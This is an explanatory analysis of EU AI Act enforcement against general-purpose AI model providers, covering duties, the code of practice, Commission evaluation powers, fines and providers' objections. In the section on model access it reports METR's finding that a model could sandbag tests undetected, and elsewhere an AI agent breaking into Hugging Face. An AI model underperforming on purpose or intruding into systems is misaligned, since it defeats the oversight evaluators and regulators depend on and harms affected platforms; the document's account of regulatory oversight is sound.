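# Enforcing the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models: who can bring a dispute, where, and with what effect

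## What the AI Act requires of model providers, and what the code of practice is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. A shorter part, Chapter V, covers the general-purpose AI models inside many of those systems and places duties on the companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce those duties, but it is much less clear who else can act when a company fails to meet them.

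The EU changed the Act days before enforcement began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the Omnibus, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive areas such as employment, or in regulated products) to December 2027 and August 2028. It also extended the Commission's supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for models by a formal legal act. The duties of model providers did not change, so commentary from before July 2026 is usually still right about them, but it is less reliable on who supervises which system and on the status of the code.

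### Which models, and which companies

A model is a component that becomes an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that other companies can build into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

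That definition contains no number, but the European Commission supplied one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which providers now treat as the starting point. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only an indicator. A model trained with ten times as much computation is too narrow to count if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below the threshold would count if it proved unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.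 However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently should expect to have to argue for its reading.

Providers have extra duties for a smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology advances. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*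 (2026), a notice from the first days of enforcement, gives examples of the large-scale risks involved: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, offensive hacking, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control.

A provider can contest this status. When it notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for instance because it performs far worse on benchmarks than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission rules out in advance the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because in its view such a model still poses the risk and the safeguards are part of managing it. If the Commission has designated a model by decision, the provider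 can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free, and wherever the company is located. A company that builds an AI system on a model, often somebody else's, is a downstream provider. Such a company becomes a model provider if it modifies the model significantly, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary of the longer document.

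It is unsettled whether a developer that sells its model only outside the EU owes these duties when another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and runs a widely used guide to the Act, thinks the developer could owe them. It relies on a recital (a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble) under which Chapter V should also apply to models that form part of an AI system, but notes that this reading has yet to be confirmed in practice.

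### The duties in Articles 52 to 55

The table follows the amended text of the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The last column covers open-source models without systemic risk.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the result | Do open-source models escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation (Art. 53(1)(a)) | All providers | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
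| Information on the model's capabilities and limits (Art. 53(1)(b)) | All providers | Companies that intend to build on the model | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law (Art. 53(1)(c)) | All providers | Nobody in particular | No |
| Summary of training content (Art. 53(1)(d)) | All providers | The public | No |
| Authorised representative in the EU (Art. 54) | Providers based outside the EU | AI Office, which can ask for a copy of the mandate | Yes |
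| Notification that a model meets the systemic-risk test (Art. 52(1)) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Commission | Not applicable |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (Art. 55(1)(a)) | The same | Nobody in particular | Not applicable |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks (Art. 55(1)(b)) | The same | Nobody in particular | Not applicable |
| Reports of serious incidents (Art. 55(1)(c)) | The same | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Not applicable |
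| Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Art. 55(1)(d)) | The same | Nobody in particular | Not applicable |

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of learning that it will. Providers can learn this before training starts, since they allocate computing power well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total computing power before the main training run and to notify it at that point if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

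The information for downstream providers must be good enough for them to understand the model and meet their own duties under the Act. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Adversarial testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, so that the provider can find its weaknesses before others do.

The authorised representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, and must keep a copy of that documentation for ten years. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Article 53 also requires every provider to cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities.

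The summary of training content is the only document in the table that a provider must publish. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Everything else stays inside the company or goes to an authority or a business partner, and confidentiality rules cover what the authorities receive. Anyone else who suspects a breach therefore starts with little evidence.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from the duty to appoint a representative if they meet certain conditions. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters (the numbers that training produces, including the weights) along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model must also not be monetised. Exempt providers must still have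 a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### When the duties apply

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models that reach the EU market after that date. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. During the year before that, the Commission expected providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff. The Omnibus changed none of these dates, though it moved many others.

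There may be disputes over which models count as older. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run, even after release, as part of the same model's life. A provider could therefore argue that a recent version, built on a base model it released in early 2025, also has until August 2027 to comply.

### The code of practice

Chapter V is short and leaves engineers to work out much of how to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that set out concrete measures. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The Act had set a deadline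 of 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July after months of negotiation, only three weeks before the duties took effect, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter gives practical steps for meeting the duty to have a copyright policy. Both are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter is far more demanding and matters only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

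Commitment 8 shows how detailed that chapter is. It covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting it. A provider must allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the document on how it manages systemic risk. It must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a healthy risk culture. An inspector could quickly check the allocation on paper, but a healthy risk culture is much harder to verify.

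Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that signs signals its intent to adhere to the code. Whether that intent is an enforceable promise is a separate dispute. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act. It must show by other adequate means that it meets them, and the Commission asks it to report how it intends to do so.

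Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the full code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe, and some much smaller firms. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

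Reports from August 2026 that Meta had accepted a European code are correct, but they concern the code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*), not the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. More than 180 organisations have signed the labelling code.

### Who enforces, and what a private claimant would need

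The Commission alone supervises model providers under Chapter V, and it can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. The AI Office does this work as part of the Commission. It has no separate legal identity, so a reference to the office is a reference to the Commission. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police AI systems in each member state, can ask the Commission to act on a model but cannot themselves proceed against its provider under Chapter V. A company first challenges a Commission decision in the General Court in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice, also in Luxembourg, hears appeals from the General Court and answers questions of EU law that national courts send to it.

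All of that is public enforcement, in which an authority decides whether to act and the penalty is usually a fine or an order. In private enforcement, a person, company or association goes to court itself, typically for damages or an order to stop. In competition law, for example, the Commission can fine a cartel, and the cartel's customers can sue for what they overpaid. The Act contains a detailed system of public enforcement for models, but how much room it leaves for private enforcement is disputed, and the dispute starts with the form of the law.

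The AI Act is a regulation, so it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", a formula that also appears at the end of the Omnibus. The duties of model providers are therefore already law in countries such as France and Poland, and judges there must treat them as law. A directive would have required each member state to pass its own law to give effect to it. Member states still need national rules to administer and enforce the Act, such as rules naming their market surveillance authorities and setting penalties for breaches involving AI systems. But the fact that a duty is part of national law does not necessarily give every injured party the right to sue over it.

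There are four competing views on how disputes over these duties should be handled. The Commission favours a single enforcer that begins with dialogue and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Providers stress the limits of those powers and their right to have the EU courts review how the Commission uses them. Others want outsiders, such as downstream providers, national authorities and the scientific panel, to be able to trigger enforcement when the Commission has not acted. Some lawyers argue that competitors, consumer associations or authors can also have the duties enforced in national courts, without waiting for the Commission.

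## The Commission's view: a single enforcer that begins with dialogue

A company trains a model once and then offers it in all 27 member states. If national authorities enforced the model rules, each could examine the same model and the same documents, and they might reach different conclusions. Article 88 instead gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", the chapter on models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The official reason, given in Recital 162, is to "make best use of the centralised Union expertise".

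### Why one authority and not 27

Supporters of central enforcement usually point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. National data protection authorities enforce it and must cooperate in cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Christoph argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that splitting the work among 27 countries slowed GDPR enforcement. Critics have also accused some national authorities of having too few resources and applying the rules inconsistently. Under the AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models deals with one authority and one reading of the law.

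The AI Act's early implementation supports the argument for a single enforcer. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points for AI systems by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. A country missing from the list may still have had an authority. Even so, if the legislators had left enforcement against model providers to these national authorities, it would probably have begun in some countries and not in others in August 2026.

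However, centralising the work does not remove the shortage of expertise. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people for supervising models alone by 2030. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but this too depends on the budget, and the same law gave the office more AI systems to supervise. If the office is too busy to pursue a provider, no other authority can do so.

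Having a single enforcer also lets political pressure be concentrated on it. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google for breaking a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump called this "robbing" American companies and threatened the EU with heavy consequences. The Commission may still withstand such pressure better than the authority of a small country that hosts a provider's European headquarters.

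### Dialogue before compulsion

The AI Office intends to continue the technical compliance dialogues it began with providers before August 2026. In its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes these informal exchanges as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and answering providers' questions. It expects to intensify them now that enforcement has begun, and to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

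There are good practical reasons to begin with dialogue. The duties on systemic risk leave much unspecified, and the provider's engineers know far more about the model than any official does. Most of the relevant providers have also signed the code of practice, so the two sides have a common list of measures to discuss. A technical conversation may improve a weak risk assessment long before a formal case could reach a decision, let alone survive a court challenge.

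The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may start before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. The dialogue is at the Office's discretion, so a provider has no right to one and cannot refuse a request for information because none took place.

Critics worry that the Commission will never go beyond dialogue. Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging her to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a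 client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Christoph compares the situation with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks they still made platforms take the law more seriously, but doesn't measure that effect. The Commission kept talking to the platforms while the cases were open, so it can combine dialogue with formal action.

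A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot see the dialogue. Days before enforcement began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". Articles 91 to 93 do not require the Commission to disclose that a dialogue took place or what came of it, so the public cannot tell whether the AI Office was questioning OpenAI in detail at the time or doing nothing.

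### Requests for information and evaluations

The mildest formal power is the request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not specify the length of the deadline. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The Commission sent such requests to providers in August 2026.

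If the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a sequence of escalating steps, but the office can evaluate a model without first requesting information if it suspects that the model poses a systemic risk.

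Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), requires the Commission to adopt a decision that specifies the means of access, the components it wants, the conditions and the deadline. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

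The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but under the regulation it can include the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while an evaluator interacts with it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. With the weights, an evaluator can find out how the model would behave if somebody removed its safeguards, whereas testing through the public interface mostly shows how it behaves with them in place.

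The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the tests. Otherwise the provider could read the evaluators' questions, learn what worries them and adjust the model to pass.

The Commission can hire independent experts to do the testing. It can select them through an open call, keep a standing list, use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it must look at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, at earlier appointments by the Commission, and at contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably sensible, because very few independent evaluators are qualified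 to assess the most advanced models, according to Christoph, and an automatic ban might have excluded many of them.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. A provider can object to an expert, but its objection can lead to removal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. Even then, under the regulation, the Commission "may" end the appointment but does not have to.

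### Requested measures and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures under Article 93. Despite the polite wording, a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can ask a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the authorised representative;
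- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission's power to request compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If the provider of such a model protects its weights badly, the Commission cannot use this power against it. The Commission can request mitigation, but only after evaluating the model and establishing a serious concern. It can also request a restriction on the model's availability or go directly to a fine. The provider can also offer to reduce the risk itself, and the Commission can make that commitment binding.

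The Act does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting that its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. In theory the Commission could make such a request over a missing document, but that would hardly be "necessary and appropriate". Wilson Sonsini describes the power as one for serious cases.

The Commission can impose a fine under Article 101 if it finds that a provider intentionally or negligently:

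- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a requested measure;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

All four grounds for a fine require intent or negligence, so a provider that prepared an answer with proper care should not be fined if the answer turns out to be wrong. Article 101 does not define negligence, so providers will have to learn from the first decisions how much checking the Commission expects.

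The Act doesn't list the "relevant provisions" either. The Future of Life Institute thinks they probably include the main duties in Articles 53 and 55 as well as procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk or appointing a representative. If so, the gap in Article 93 matters less, because the Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 even where it can't directly request compliance.

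The maximum fine on each of the four grounds is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with an annual turnover of €300 million therefore faces a maximum of €15 million, or 5% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million.

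The fixed amount is therefore hardest on small companies. A start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than that, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. For AI systems, the Omnibus limits many fines to the lower of the two figures for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers.

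A provider with a turnover of €20 billion that misleads the Commission about its model risks a fine of up to €600 million, or 3% of turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer a request for information or refuse access. On a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €200 million. The 1% and €7.5 million figures match Article 99(5), which concerns incorrect information about AI systems and does not apply to models.

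In a sentence about how to calculate amounts, Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which grows with each day of non-compliance. The procedural regulation repeats the phrase. But neither text empowers the Commission to impose such payments on model providers. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to hand over its weights, but it cannot charge the provider for each further day of delay.

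### One case, from opening to reopening

The procedural regulation, which sets out how a case proceeds, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission had gained the power to impose fines eight days earlier.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a provider answers a request for information by saying it has tested its newest model for dangerous hacking skills. An employee later tells the AI Office that the tests never took place. The AI Office can investigate without opening formal proceedings. It can send further requests, evaluate the model and request measures.

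The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An untested model that might help people attack hospitals could meet that standard, but an incomplete training summary almost certainly would not. A provider may well argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the Act did not grant, because interim measures appear in the procedural regulation but not in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101 of the Act.

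The Commission can then open proceedings that may lead to a fine, but it doesn't have to. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The provider also has a right to see the file and can challenge the fine in the EU courts. In this example, it might argue that it relied in good faith on a contractor who claimed to have run the tests. The main question would then be whether the provider was negligent in not checking.

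If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must first let that provider comment.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the measures it requested do not work, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The regulation presents these as examples, so there may be other reasons. Because models change quickly, a provider should not treat a closing decision as lasting confirmation that it complies.

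### How long the Commission has

The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, but it limits how long the Commission can wait before imposing a fine. The basic period is five years from the conduct. Each step the Commission takes in its investigation or proceedings restarts this period, up to ten years in total. The table continues the example and leaves out the EU's detailed rules for counting days.

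| Date | Event | Latest date for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The provider gives a misleading answer | 1 March 2032 |
| 1 June 2030 | The Commission opens proceedings | 1 June 2035 |
| 1 February 2034 | The Commission sends another request for information | 1 March 2037 |

Without the outer limit, the last request would have extended the period to February 2039. Court proceedings can still extend the limit, because time does not count while a case about the Commission's decision is pending. If the Commission imposed a fine in 2036 and the EU courts annulled it after 18 months, the limit would move to 1 September 2038, and the Commission could use the remaining time to adopt a corrected decision.

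If a breach continues, the five years begin only when it ends, so a provider that never publishes its training summary cannot simply wait for the period to expire. Once a decision imposing a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine, and steps to enforce payment restart that period as well.

These rules make it easier for the Commission to begin with dialogue, because an invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the five-year period. The regulation does not mention technical compliance dialogues. They might count as action "for the purpose of its investigation", but a provider could argue that an informal conversation to clarify its duties was not part of any investigation. If the AI Office is worried about running out of time, a formal invitation would be safer.

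### A separate track for AI systems

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, under different rules. The original Act gave it this role where the same company provides both the model and the system, to avoid overlapping supervision (Recital 161). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, rewrote Article 75 to make this competence exclusive and extend it to cases where one company provides the model and another in the same corporate group provides the system. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, such as a chatbot inside a social network.

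National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a company's own model. These are systems related to products under EU product safety law, such as medical devices, systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The AI Office supervises the companies that provide the other systems, but it supervises the businesses that use them only if those businesses belong to the same group as the provider.

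For these systems, Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office powers it does not have over models. Its officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, calling the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and recover the full cost of its enforcement work when it finds non-compliance.

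| | Models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | AI systems under the AI Office (Articles 75 to 75d) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of business premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Technical access | Can include weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Access to the AI system and explanations of it |
| Intent or negligence | Necessary for a fine | Not a condition for finding non-compliance |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Ceilings in Article 99, which depend on the infringement |
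| Daily penalties | No | Yes, up to 5% |
| Publication of decisions | No express duty in Article 101 or the procedural regulation | Compulsory for decisions on commitments, non-compliance and penalties |
| Limitation period for fines | Five years, with restarts up to ten | Five years, with a further act to specify restarts |

The daily penalty can be up to 5% of either "average daily income" or "worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous financial year. The more plausible basis is average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €55 million, so the penalty could reach about €2.7 million a day, or €82 million after 30 days. Taken literally, the wording could also allow 5% of a whole year's turnover every day. For the same company, that would be €1 billion a day, which would hardly meet the same article's requirement that the penalty be proportionate.

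### A company that supplies both a model and a chatbot

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion trains a model with systemic risk and offers it to the public through its own chatbot. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules on models still apply when a company integrates a model into an AI system, so the company cannot avoid them by selling only the chatbot. It therefore has duties for both the model and the chatbot. The AI Office enforces both sets of duties, but the powers it can use depend on which duty the company may have broken.

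Suppose the chatbot gives users workable instructions for making a biological weapon. The most obvious question is whether the company assessed and mitigated the model's systemic risks, as Article 55 requires. The AI Office can demand documents, test the model with access to its weights and request that the company reduce the risk, but it cannot use its powers over models to search the company's offices or impose a daily penalty.

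Now suppose the chatbot produces realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that do this if the provider intended it, or if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Because this is a rule on AI systems, the AI Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, order it to correct the problem and impose daily penalties until it does. It has the same powers if the chatbot fails to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

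In practice the two investigations could overlap. Article 75a limits the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. If officials inspecting the chatbot found emails showing that the company had invented its safety tests, they could apparently use those emails in a case about the model. The company would probably object that the AI Office was using the chatbot to get around the lack of an inspection power for models. A recital in the Omnibus gives that objection some support, since it says the office may not avoid the limits on one of its powers over systems by relying on a more general one. But the recital does not deal with evidence that passes from a case about a system to a case about a model.

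If the company also builds a tool for judges on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. The same split applies if it licenses the model to an unrelated company that builds a recruitment tool. If an authority investigating either tool finds that the fault lies in the model, it would have to ask the Commission to act.

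## The providers' view: limited powers and review by the EU courts

The European Commission investigates model providers, decides whether they have broken the Act and sets their fines. A provider can accept a single enforcer and still object to how much power it holds. Providers argue that the Commission must stay within the powers the legislators gave it, ask for no more than it needs, and leave companies enough time and information to defend themselves. If it fails to, providers can go to the EU courts.

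The industry made this case in detail in April 2026, when the Commission consulted on a draft of the procedural regulation. The main source is *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the response from CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised many of the same objections.

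### Access to the model

The industry's first objection was that the draft went beyond Article 92, which does not mention weights, hosting infrastructure or employee-level access. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to rely first on documents, then on programming interfaces, and to seek deeper access only as a last resort.

The Act partly supports this. Requests for information normally come before an evaluation, and Article 78 limits authorities to data they strictly need. But the Commission can skip the requests when it investigates systemic risks, and Article 92 does not require it to try interfaces before other tools.

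The weights are the most sensitive item. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards or retrain it for other uses. BSA cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways of attacking them. BSA argues that regulators cannot sensibly tell developers to guard their weights and then order them to give third parties access, and that less trustworthy governments would soon demand the same. It also points out that the code of practice does not require signatories to give outside evaluators the weights. They can instead offer access through an interface, testing on their premises or a secure hardware environment.

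*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's reply to the same consultation, takes the other side. Uuk cites the evaluation organisation METR, which said its tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. This is a good argument against relying on interfaces alone. However, Uuk says METR needed access to the model's internal reasoning, so the example does not show that evaluators must take away a copy of the weights. The Commission could address much of both sides' concerns by testing with full access on the provider's own hardware, since its decision must specify the conditions of access anyway.

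Providers also objected to switching off their logs during an evaluation. CCIA Europe argued that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. BSA argued that without logs, a provider cannot verify what the evaluators did with their access. If weights leaked during an unlogged evaluation, it would be hard to establish who took them. BSA proposed that both sides agree on a logging protocol in advance. Uuk supported the Commission's rule, because a provider that can watch the tests can adapt the model to them.

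In practice, providers do not always control the infrastructure their models run on. Many models run on other companies' cloud platforms, and an open-source model may run on thousands of machines unknown to its developer. BSA wanted the regulation to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. The final text does not include this limit, but a fine requires intent or negligence, so the Commission could probably not fine a provider for failing to give access to another company's data centre.

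### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission adopted the final regulation on 20 July 2026. Compared with the March draft, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes at length, the final text gives providers some procedural concessions but narrows the Commission's powers very little.

| Issue | Draft of March 2026 | What industry asked for | Final text of July 2026 |
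|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | A waiver for complex cases | 50 pages, no waiver |
| Access to the model | Open-ended list, including weights and employee-level access | Interfaces first, deeper access as a last resort | Similar list, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
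| Logging | Commission may require the provider to "disable and remove" it | No such power | Commission may require the provider to "disable" it |
| Independent experts | No formal way to object | A right to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Sharing of real-time data | Commission defines the method | Consultation with the provider | Commission may invite the provider to propose a method |
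| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only on significant new evidence | "At any time" removed, but the list of reasons is not exhaustive |
| Interim measures | Possible before proceedings open | No such power, or at least a hearing and a "direct and immediate" risk | Power kept without either condition |
| Oral hearing | None | A right to request one, and an independent hearing officer | None |

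AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked for access "necessary and proportionate" to the evaluation's objectives, a stricter standard than "appropriate". The difference may not matter much in court, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law and binds the Commission whether or not the regulation includes it.

The new right to comment on experts has limits. CCIA Europe worried that an expert who evaluated several competing providers might leak secrets between them, even by accident. The final text doesn't prohibit experts from evaluating competing providers, and relies instead on its general rules on experts' independence and confidentiality.

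### Defence rights

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on checking products. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before adopting the measure, the authority must give the provider at least ten working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent. In urgent cases, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

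Article 94 of the Act applies these rules to model providers "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). They probably cover a request to withdraw a model as well as a fine. This partly answers CCIA Europe's complaint that the rule on interim measures includes no right to be heard, because Article 94 applies even where the procedural regulation doesn't address the matter. But the provider may get a hearing only after the model has left the market.

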